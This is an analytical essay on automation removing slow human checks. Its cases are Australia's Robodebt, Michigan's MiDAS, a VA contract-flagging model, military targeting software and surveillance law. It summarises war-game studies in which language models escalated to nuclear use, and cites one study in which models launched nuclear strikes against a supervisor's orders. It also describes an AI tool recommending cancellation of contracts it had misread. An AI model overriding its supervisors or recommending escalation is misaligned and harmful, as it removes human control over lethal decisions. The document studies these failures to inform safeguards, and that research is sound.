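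The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and a public database held the correct figures. The flagged contracts included several for internet service and one for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model extracted none of the requested details from the lift contract, but still recommended cancelling it because it found no evidence of patient care.

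ProPublica found that the only instructions that seemed to respond to earlier mistakes dealt with contracts the model had wrongly failed to flag. None dealt with contracts it had wrongly flagged. Israeli officers also adjusted their software in one direction, lowering Lavender's threshold when they ran short of targets.

Lavingia said he gave the list to department employees and that no contract ended "without human review". The department said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. These reviewers may well have caught many mistakes, and Lavingia said they corrected the false values. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Those earlier limits do not prove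 that the later reviews were equally hasty.

Twenty-five people could have properly checked all 2,000 flagged contracts in four weeks, at two hours per contract. They could have left the unflagged contracts for later, because wrongly keeping one would have wasted money but would not have interrupted a service.

The department said it cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all. ProPublica could match at least two dozen to the tool's list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. We don't know how many of the others the tool influenced or how many cancellations were mistakes. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the department's inspector general to find out.

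### Checking facts and limiting volume

| System | What the slow work did | How long the automated decisions ran |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Checked income with employers and limited the number of cases | July 2015 to November 2019 |
| MiDAS | Checked facts and judged whether someone had meant to deceive | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Veterans' contracts | Made a review of every contract impractical | From March 2025, with no known end date |

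In Robodebt we can roughly separate the effect of dropping the checks with employers from the effect of handling more cases. If the department had dropped the checks but still handled only 20,000 cases a year, it could have made unlawful claims against at most 87,000 people by November 2019, a fifth of the actual number. If it had kept the checks and expanded, it would have needed many times more staff, but most of the false debts would not have existed. The checks were an open safeguard, because the department used them to establish what the law required it to know. The limit of 20,000 cases a year was closer to a hidden safeguard, since it came from the cost of the work.

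The limit on investigations also led officers to choose the discrepancies most likely to be real overpayments. Glenn noted that the full rollout reached lower-risk cases, which may have included more people who owed nothing. The error rate could therefore have risen with volume even if the method had stayed the same. The error rate in an air campaign could rise for the same reason once staff have worked through the clearest targets.

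The software was only partly to blame. From July 2015, a year before the online system opened, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 cases. Everyone who responded could still speak to an officer, but staff no longer got the facts from employers. That had been the most important check, and the department removed it before automating the rest.

The veterans' department had no earlier check to remove. Its press secretary said that, as far as the department knew, nobody had ever done a review of this kind. Many contracts were safe because reading them all would have taken too long. The work of reading them was therefore a hidden safeguard, though a weak one, since DOGE had begun cancelling contracts before it had the tool.

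### Why appeals did not replace the checks

In Australia and Michigan, appeals failed to replace slow checks made before a decision, even though the appeals that went ahead often succeeded. In theory, appeals can replace those checks at a lower cost, because staff need to examine only the cases that people dispute.

The first problem was that many people never appealed. Robodebt letters often went to old addresses, and some people first heard of their debt from a collection agency. To push people online, the department deliberately left out of its letters the phone number of the team that could help. In Michigan, people appealed only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud findings, or 7 percent, so appeals could not have corrected errors in the other 93 percent. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the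 state's auditor, only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The auditor also found that inadequate notices in 2014 had prevented people from appealing in time.

People who did object had to produce the evidence that officers used to collect. The department could compel an employer to hand over records, but a former employee could only ask for them. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, yet it now asked about earnings from up to six years earlier. A man whom Glenn calls Mr S had worked as a casual security guard for a company that no longer existed. He said officials had refused to accept his bank statements. The department eventually cut his debt from A$3,777 to zero.

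Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed and kept using averaging for everyone else. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission found that the department had avoided bad publicity by not appealing these rulings to the tribunal's second tier, where they would have become public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

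People with power therefore knew about the problem long before they stopped it. Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by December 2016, about three months after the full rollout. The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, then resumed it after Glenn's report in April. The system ran until shortly after the government's top legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, found in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

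Glenn's investigation might have ended the scheme sooner, but like the later reviewers of the Belgrade embassy target, he relied for information on the people whose work he was supposed to check. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues during the preparation of the 2015 proposal.

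In Michigan, the pressure came from outside the agency. Associated Press (2017) reports that Congressman Sander Levin requested the review that produced the 93 percent figure, and that the state then reassigned the agency's director. By that time, the computer had not decided a case alone for well over a year.

### Human mistakes and backlogs

Staff also make errors. When Ms H asked the Australian department to reassess her debt, a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked for the whole year. In the 12 months to September 2016, after Michigan had largely returned fraud decisions to staff, judges changed or reversed 41 percent of all the agency decisions they reviewed. The error rate across all decisions was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal bad decisions than good ones.

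Slow checks also keep people waiting. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a state audit found about 800,000 open fraud investigations in Michigan in December 2022, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of them. Some of those claims were presumably fraudulent, but anyone with a genuine claim went without the money. The US veterans' department receives more than 2 million disability claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one, so roughly 700,000 people are waiting at any time.

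In Australia, the old process left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined, and some were real overpayments. The royal commission thought the 20,000 cases that officers examined had probably yielded most of the money. If so, the backlog was less costly than one would expect from its size, and the department had little to gain by clearing it with a cruder method.

### What carries over to targeting

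Fresh evidence is important for checking both welfare debts and targets. Australian officers prevented false debts when they asked employers for pay records, while Michigan's investigators repeated the computer's mistake when they relied on the same quarterly wages. In Minab, too, people reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The welfare error rates don't apply to targeting systems, however, because those systems make different mistakes. Michigan's 85 percent came from treating mismatched wage records as proof of dishonesty.

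Robodebt also shows the danger of treating silence as confirmation. The department assumed that people who did not reply had no good answer, but many had never seen the letter. Central Command staff reportedly made a similar assumption when they expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. The people inside a building on a target list cannot correct the file, because nobody tells them it exists. The attacking force therefore has to bear the entire burden of proof before the strike.

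A welfare agency can at least cancel a debt and return the money, although Justice Beach noted many documented deaths connected with Robodebt. An investigation into a mistaken strike can protect only people whom later strikes might hit, and only if it finishes in time. ProPublica published its findings about the veterans' contracts 80 days after Lavingia wrote the tool, while the full extent of the errors in Michigan took much longer to emerge. At their average pace in the first month in Iran, American and Israeli forces would have struck more than 34,000 targets in 80 days.

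## Escalation: what war games with fast machines and language models show

A low error rate does not protect against escalation, because a campaign can hit every intended building and still start or widen a war. Escalation is also harder to study than error, because serious crises are rare and have many causes. Researchers have tried to study it through war games, in which players act for governments in an invented crisis. In the most recent games, the players are often language models.

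### Four ways faster targeting could cause escalation

People may have less time to discover a false alarm. Suppose that every five minutes, staff see through half of the false alarms that still look real. If a commander waits 15 minutes before responding, one false alarm in eight still looks real. If faster procedures cut the wait to five minutes, one in two does, so a false alarm is four times as likely to cause an attack. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, list shorter decision times among five factors that recur on the paths from smaller conflicts to catastrophe. They note that leaders in the Cold War had hours to decide, but they judge only the direction of the effect, not its size. Researchers could use logs of past alarms to help estimate the size. The danger would be confirmed if staff had often learned the truth only after a faster procedure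 would have acted.

A ready target list can also make a war easier to start. If staff need months to prepare targets, the dispute may cool or the government may change in the meantime. Israel reportedly helped persuade the United States to attack Iran by showing it a long list of targets, although the source of that story had reason to exaggerate. Minutes of meetings would be better evidence if they showed that leaders rejected an attack for lack of targets and approved it once the list was ready, with the threat and their aims unchanged. Comparing how often governments with long and short lists go to war would be weaker evidence, because governments that already intend to attack are likely to build long lists first.

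A campaign that never runs out of targets may never pause. A pause gives the opponent time to offer terms and gives leaders an occasion to ask whether they have achieved their aim. The law does not prompt leaders to ask this, according to Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*. Commanders weigh civilian harm against military gain one strike at a time, so each new lawful target permits some further harm, and the law sets no limit on the total. To confirm that this leads to escalation, investigators would need to find that strikes continued after the military had reported its aims achieved, that staff had added new kinds of target to keep going, and that the opponent widened the war in response. The record is mixed. American bombers stood idle in Korea in October 1950, but the war grew the next month, and strikes on Iran continued in July 2026 after the target bank had reportedly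 almost run out.

Finally, an opponent that expects a fast attack may strike early. If a country with 200 missile launchers expects to lose 20 on the first day of a war, it can wait to see whether an attack is real. If it expects to lose 160, it has a strong reason to fire at the first warning, or to let junior officers decide whether to fire. The best evidence of this would be orders in which the opponent gives the speed of the expected attack as its reason for firing early. Moving launchers into hiding would be weaker evidence, because hidden launchers are harder to destroy and their owner may therefore feel less pressure to fire early.

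### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

The most famous false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983. The Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations between the two countries were already very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

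Petrov reported that the alarm was false because he thought the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines. Petrov was able to put his doubt into a report that his superiors could use, unlike the analyst who telephoned about the Belgrade target.

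A missile from the American mainland took about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, and ground radar could see it only late in its flight. The satellites caused the false alarm, but their early warning also gave Petrov time to doubt it. The danger would have come from a rule that turned the satellites' warning directly into a launch, and slower detection would not have made him safer.

The incident is weak evidence of how often doubt helps. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the officers above him might also have waited for radar. He described his reasoning years later and said he had been far from certain. If the attack had been real, the same doubts would have delayed the Soviet response, and nobody would call the incident a success. Even if officers had judged ten such alarms correctly without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

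### RAND's game with autonomous weapons

In 2020 RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American military, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues had people play governments in a future East Asian crisis that set the United States and its allies against China. The players could choose how much freedom to give their autonomous weapons, and they used these settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert.

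The researchers concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A machine with standing permission to return fire can do so before anyone has considered what the other side intended. The researchers also suggested that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that an opponent may be more willing to shoot at an empty aircraft because doing so seems less serious.

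This speed was in the weapons' reactions, not in the preparation of targets. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways AI could lead a state into war. Automated defences could start the fighting themselves, for example when two sides' underwater drones meet, or decision-support systems could influence leaders who still make the choice. RAND's result concerns automated defences, while Maven and the Gospel are decision-support systems. The weapons in RAND's game were also imaginary, so the game depended on assumptions about how they would behave. It shows a way that fast machines could cause escalation, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would.

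### Language models as heads of state

The early experiments with language models are now mainly of historical interest. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. Each simulation had eight nations, and there were three scenarios, according to *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a critical blog post about a later experiment. The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and a separate language model described the consequences.

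All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which better reasoning did not remove the danger, and models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders.

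Most of this research doesn't compare language models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues did so in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), giving the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, to language models and to national security experts (214 of them, according to the blog post). Later summaries differ on the result, and the more cautious one is safer to rely on. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the original wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario.

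### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, ran the experiment that attracted the most attention. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The 21 games totaled 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

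At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. Payne reports that both sides also engaged in nuclear signalling, which covers threats and alerts, in 95 percent of games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) refers to this second figure. After one side made a nuclear move of any kind, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

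The scoring rules encouraged this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the territory score and cited it in their reasoning. Keeping civilians alive did not count toward winning. A leader who held back while the other side escalated automatically lost territory, whereas in a real crisis restraint may win allies or avoid a disaster.

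Random accidents also pushed the games toward escalation. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and no accident made a move milder. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and in two of them an accident had replaced a less severe move chosen by GPT-5.2. An accident could also turn a demonstration of nuclear weapons into their use, which may explain some of the tactical strikes.

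In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often when there was a deadline. It used them in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline and in one of its six appearances in games without one, counting a game against itself as two appearances. If the type of game made no difference, a split that extreme would occur only about 0.3 percent of the time. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so, as Payne acknowledges, the deadline may not be the whole cause.

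The deadline fixed the turn on which a losing position would become final, but it did not give the models less time to think. The result therefore does not prove that haste causes escalation. GPT-5.2 faced certain defeat, which a country can face however slowly its staff work.

### Tests of later models

Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of Payne's games with models released later in 2026, but several researchers have run related tests. The largest is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by a team from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has also built a language model for American defence work. The team asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios that concerned a crisis or war, the models chose among five options, from no escalation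 to the use of nuclear weapons.

Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers to these crises. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies, since China, for example, has promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

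These results look very different from Payne's, partly because risk accumulates over many decisions. His games averaged about 31 decisions. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, 47 percent of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. To reach 95 percent, the chance would have to be about 9 percent per decision. An adviser that rarely recommends disaster can still be dangerous if leaders consult it many times in one crisis.

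Touchent's test shows how much the set-up matters. He asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation, and he told the models that their leaders expected them to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when its side was already winning easily. When the prompt was in Japanese, it never launched. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, although the strategic situation was the same.

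GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, which makes the effect of the set-up easy to see.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose or recommended nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real country, one question at a time | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a country against another nuclear power | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | The same, but defeat becomes final on a set turn | 8 of 8 appearances |
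| Touchent, in English | Advises a country whose opponent cannot retaliate | 100 percent of runs |

The rates in Payne's games may include accidents. Even so, no single number describes how willing this model is to use nuclear weapons, and the same is probably true of the others. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something milder on others.

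The problem persists in newer models. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so a result for one model may not hold even for another from the same company. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game in which AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute, and they answer the title's question with "We Don't Know."

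### What the games prove about target production

In most of these games, the models played presidents or their closest advisers. Targeting software such as Maven has a narrower job. It can help an officer find a missile launcher and choose a weapon, but it doesn't decide whether to go to war or accept a ceasefire. A model's tendency to launch in a game would matter for targeting mainly if it also affected which options the model proposed or how it described them. Jensen and colleagues raise this concern about nuclear policy, but their test doesn't measure what a human leader does with the advice.

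In games where a language model also acts as referee, some of the escalation may come from the referee. If a player orders a naval patrol and the referee describes it as a blockade, the referee has given the other side a reason to retaliate. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication". Matlin thinks such games can expose a model's weaknesses but cannot prove that it is safe to use. So the failures they reveal deserve attention, but the percentages they produce should not be used as forecasts.

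Most of the experiments also have no human players for comparison. People in the RAND game escalated too, and in November 1950 MacArthur declared almost every village in North Korea a target. Payne contrasts his models with human leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but he admits that luck may partly explain this record. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) partly addresses the lack of a human comparison by checking its models' moves against records of real territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. But real leaders knew that any deaths would be real, and no player in a game, human or not, faces that.

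The most important gap in the language-model experiments is that they did not vary how quickly targets became available or how long anyone had to decide, so they can't show what happens when a bottleneck disappears. A direct test would give human teams the same crisis and information, but half would get a complete target list after an hour and half after a day. If 20 percent of the slow teams escalated and 40 percent of the fast ones did, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to detect the difference reliably. That would be expensive, but Lamparth and colleagues have shown that more than 200 experts will take part in such a study.

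### Fast analysis and fast commitment

Faster analysis could also prevent wars. Renic (2026) sets out this argument, then rejects it, in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*. Leaders have often overestimated their chances of winning, and some have gone to war out of fear or a wish for revenge. Software that examined more evidence, unaffected by these emotions, might show them that a war would fail or that a limited strike would probably escalate. Peters (2026) also suggests in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", but insists that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

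Renic answers that the important things are hard to measure. Wars differ in what counts as success, and their results depend on morale and luck as well as on weapons. In Libya in 2011, he says, good software would have correctly predicted a quick military victory for NATO but could still have missed the political collapse that followed. A precise percentage might then make leaders overconfident.

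This objection is strong against a single probability of success but weaker against software that lists the ways an opponent might respond, because leaders can examine such a list without trusting a number. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found is a more immediate problem. A leader may get a warning against a strike from a model, then ask again and get a recommendation for it. Leaders who want a war could keep asking until they get the answer they like.

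Whether speed helps depends on whether it shortens the analysis, from first report to recommendation, or brings forward the commitment to an irreversible action. Suppose a government has 30 minutes to respond to a threat. If its staff need 20 minutes for the analysis, its leaders have 10 minutes to deliberate. If software cuts the analysis to 5 minutes and the deadline stays the same, the leaders have 25 minutes. But if the armed forces use the new speed to strike after 10 minutes, the leaders have only 5.

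Leaders may not get the full benefit of the time saved, even if the deadline stays the same. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, so they may use the minutes that staff save to read it. Leaders also face military pressure to commit sooner. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), a researcher at the US National Defense University, sees an advantage in "accelerating commitment" so that the opponent has fewer ways to respond, and accepts that this leaves less opportunity for political intervention. Annett still wants people to keep direct control of decisions that commit a country to action, because that helps to control escalation.

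Armed forces could find out which kind of speed they have gained by recording when each recommendation was ready and when the order followed. If the interval grew after new software arrived, leaders gained time to think, whereas if it shrank, they were committing faster too. At the start of a large war, the interval may still be long regardless of the software. Before the attack on Iran, the United States spent several weeks moving ships and aircraft into position, and its leaders could have changed their minds at any point. Leaders don't have that time when an opponent's missile launcher appears for ten minutes during a crisis, so faster targeting is most likely to rush their decisions in such cases.

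## Rules that replace a lost bottleneck

Police surveillance is an example of a practical limit that became law. Secretly following a suspect once took a team of officers, so American police could follow only a few people for long. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, but watching someone on a public road did not count as one. Most people's movements stayed private because following them was expensive. GPS devices and mobile phones removed that expense, and since 2012 the Supreme Court has been deciding which rules should replace it.

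### From five cars to a phone company

In their January 2014 essay *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani calculated how much cheaper tracking had become. According to TelecomTV, they put an FBI agent's pay at $50 an hour and assumed that a secret pursuit needs five agents. Cars raise the cost to $275 an hour, according to Gizmodo's *It’s Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone*. Hiding a radio transmitter in the suspect's belongings saved little, because officers still had to stay close enough to pick up its signal.

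The Dish's *Digital Stakeouts Are Dirt Cheap* (2014) gives the fees phone companies charged in 2009 and the cost ratios between the other methods. The remaining costs can be calculated from these figures.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost of 28 days, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio transmitter | About $110 | About $74,000 |
| Phone company's location data | $0.04 to $4.17 | $27 to $2,800 |
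| GPS device on the car | About $0.36 | About $240 |

For what it once cost to follow one person for four weeks, police could now follow 775 people by GPS. *The Cost of Surveillance* (Soltani, 2014) summarises two researchers' proposal that courts treat a new technique as a search if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. Under this rule, GPS tracking would count as a search, but the radio transmitter that the Supreme Court allowed in the 1980s would not.

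The rule is clear, but its result depends on which techniques the court compares. If each new technique is nine times cheaper than the last, none of them fails the test, yet after three steps surveillance is 729 times cheaper. To catch this, courts would have to compare every technique with the original team of officers.

### What the Supreme Court restored

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had put a GPS device on a man's car and tracked it for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*, but for different reasons. The majority objected to the officers attaching the device, while Justice Samuel Alito objected to the long tracking itself. He argued that before computers, practical limits had protected privacy more than any law had. Four weeks of traditional surveillance would have needed a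 large team. In a passage quoted by TeachPrivacy, he wrote that people had assumed the police "simply could not" record every movement of a car for so long. Four other justices shared his view.

*Jones* left a large gap, because police who can get a phone's location from the phone company don't need to attach anything. Alito also didn't say how many days of tracking were too many. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court partly closed the gap by ruling that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone company's records of where a phone has been. These records let police look back at the movements of people whom nobody suspected at the time, which no team of officers could do. But the government could still argue that a short stretch of data was different, or that people gave up their privacy by choosing to share their location with an app.

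The Court rejected both arguments on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the crime. The data led them to Okello Chatrie. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) holds that obtaining the data was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours. Google's service recorded a phone's position 720 times a day on average, compared with 101 times for the records in *Carpenter*, and could place it within about 20 metres. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that new technology should not change "what individuals had reasonably thought they could withhold from the Government", as CyberScoop reports. The vote was 6–3, with Alito arguing in dissent that Chatrie had given his data to Google voluntarily (AP (2026)).

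The ruling does not ban such requests. The National Constitution Center explains that the justices sent the case back to an appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. The ruling also concerned data that police had demanded, and the government can buy location data instead. Ankney's *Data Mining* describes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of Near Intelligence, which bought data on more than a billion devices from brokers and sold it to contractors, who passed it on to military and intelligence agencies. If courts treat buying data differently from demanding it, agencies can buy what they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

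A warrant requires police to justify each search to an outside reviewer. But it doesn't make tracking expensive again, so police with enough warrants can still follow 775 people on the old budget. The reviewer can also fail. A magistrate approved the warrant in Chatrie's case, and a federal judge later found that it "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment. The judge let prosecutors use the evidence anyway because the officers had acted in good faith.

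It also took seven years to get from the robbery to the ruling that set these rules. An air campaign may be over in weeks, so armed forces would need their rules before the war begins.

### Capping the number of strikes or slowing each one

A cap on daily strikes would be the simplest replacement for a lost bottleneck in targeting, but no prominent organisation or legislator seems to have proposed one. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examined six bills on military AI that US senators introduced in May and June, and found that none dealt with the pace or scale of operations. It notes that the American military tends to resist limits on either, but urges legislators to consider how fast-moving campaigns can include safeguards.

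A daily cap on strikes would limit the number of mistakes per day without catching any particular mistake. Airwars counted 17,000 targets that American and Israeli forces struck in Iran in 40 days, or 425 a day. If 1 percent were mistakes, that would be 170 wrong strikes. With a cap of 200 a day, the same 40 days would produce 80 wrong strikes. But if the war continued until the forces had struck all 17,000 targets, it would last 85 days and produce 170 again. A cap prevents mistakes only if commanders drop some targets or use the extra time to check targets before striking.

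The cap would also be easy to evade. A commander could count a whole base as one target, or treat the cap as a quota and fill it every day with whatever was available. NATO's demand for 2,000 targets in Kosovo showed how staff can come to treat a number as a goal.

In *Governing Acceleration*, published in Oxford Political Review, Oxford undergraduate Anisha Mohammed proposes slowing down individual decisions instead. She suggests "structured delays" for especially risky decisions and compulsory human review before a conflict escalates. The effect of such a rule depends largely on whether staff must work on the decision or only wait. If every target must wait 24 hours, a force loses one day at the start and then strikes as many targets a day as before, and nobody has to open the file in the meantime. Requiring at least two hours' work on each target would give someone a real chance to notice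 a mistake, although a reviewer with nothing new to read could leave the file open until the time was up.

A minimum evidence requirement is harder to satisfy in this way. For example, a rule could require two sources that don't rely on each other, at least one of them recent. This would catch targets that rest on a single informant or an old database entry. Staff could still meet the rule on paper by citing two reports from the same informant, so the file would have to show where each report's information came from. None of the Senate bills goes this far. The closest, by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would send uncertain or unusual results from AI systems to people for extra review. Just Security points out that the bills don't specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

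### A second reviewer and a policy adviser

Mohammed also suggests independent teams to challenge a computer's recommendations. They would replace a check that the older planning process provided without a special rule. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said traditional planning had built-in checks because it brought together many people with different expertise. An AI system may consider the same factors, he said, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer.

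A second reviewer can catch the first reviewer's misidentification of a building if they have separate evidence and the authority to stop the strike, as British officers in Saudi Arabia did in 2003. A reviewer who sees the first signature before the evidence will find it easier to agree. It would be better to show the second reviewer only the evidence and ask what the building is.

Commanders could also add false targets to the queue to test whether the review still works. If reviewers caught 45 out of 50, their true detection rate would probably be between 78 and 97 percent. If they caught only 20, their approval would mean little. Someone would have to make sure every false target was removed from the queue before an aircraft took off.

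A lawful strike on a correctly identified target can still be unwise, because it may anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, divide an alliance or lose the cooperation of local people. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser asks "should we?" Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wants to protect the judgement that prevents unwise strikes, but thinks Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. Allied governments should agree now which judgements must stay with people.

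Better identification can't settle whether a target is worth striking, but the policy adviser could make commanders consider that question for each target, as scarce staff time once did. With 1,000 targets to consider in an eight-hour shift, however, one adviser would have about 29 seconds for each. The adviser would probably approve whole categories in advance, such as all radar stations, and might never see the one beside a foreign embassy. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would allow similar grouping for accountability. It would make a named commander responsible for each engagement "or class of engagements", so one signature could cover hundreds of strikes if a class can be that large.

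To avoid this, governments could tell staff which cases must go to the adviser individually. These might include targets near a border, in a capital city or close to a third country's site. Truman's question about burning Sinuiju was one such case.

### Old records and public maps

A limit on the age of target data would directly address the problem of buildings whose use has changed. The problem extends well beyond Minab: The Decoder reports that some of the American military's target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. American rules already limit the age of images used to forecast civilian harm, but nobody seems to have formally proposed a similar limit for evidence of what a building is used for.

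Such a limit would require few staff. If a target bank holds 10,000 sites and someone must recheck each of them every 180 days, staff have to complete about 56 checks a day. At two hours each, that takes 14 people working eight-hour shifts. If the software blocked expired targets from reaching a commander, staff in a hurry couldn't forget the check.

The rule is weak if it doesn't define what counts as a check. An analyst could attach a new satellite image, see the same roof and update the date. The record would then look current even though nobody had asked who used the building. The file should therefore give separate dates for the latest image and for the last time someone established the building's function, along with the evidence for that function. Commanders would also need permission to waive the limit in emergencies, but if they waived it for most targets, the rule would no longer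 have any effect.

Software could do part of this work. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic check of the target list against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine, according to The Decoder. This would catch schools, clinics and shops that are on public maps but missing from the military's records.

A map of schools wouldn't help protect unmapped buildings, families sheltering in an ordinary house, or people and vehicles. Another Just Security article lists several strikes on people and vehicles. The 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had loaded water containers into his car. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters near the Lebanese border after they had also been handling water containers. In April 2024 Israeli forces killed aid workers in a clearly marked World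 Central Kitchen convoy.

False alarms could turn the map check into a formality. Suppose it flags 102 of 1,000 targets and only two of those flagged are schools. A reviewer who has correctly cleared 50 false alarms in a row may clear the next flag without looking. Reviewers could also wrongly assume that a target without a flag is safe to strike, as staff reportedly did when Maven raised no warning about Minab. An enemy could also label a missile store as a school on a public map, so a flag should lead to a closer look and not automatically remove the target.

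### What the reviewers would cost

If each of 1,000 targets a day needs two hours of review, the work takes 2,000 hours a day, which requires 250 people on eight-hour shifts.

| Situation | Hours of review | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day, one reviewer each | 2,000 a day | 250 |
| 1,000 targets a day, two independent reviewers each | 4,000 a day | 500 |
| 500 targets a day | 1,000 a day | 125 |
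| 5,000 targets a day | 10,000 a day | 1,250 |
| 1,000 fixed targets in the four weeks before a war | 2,000 in total | 13 |

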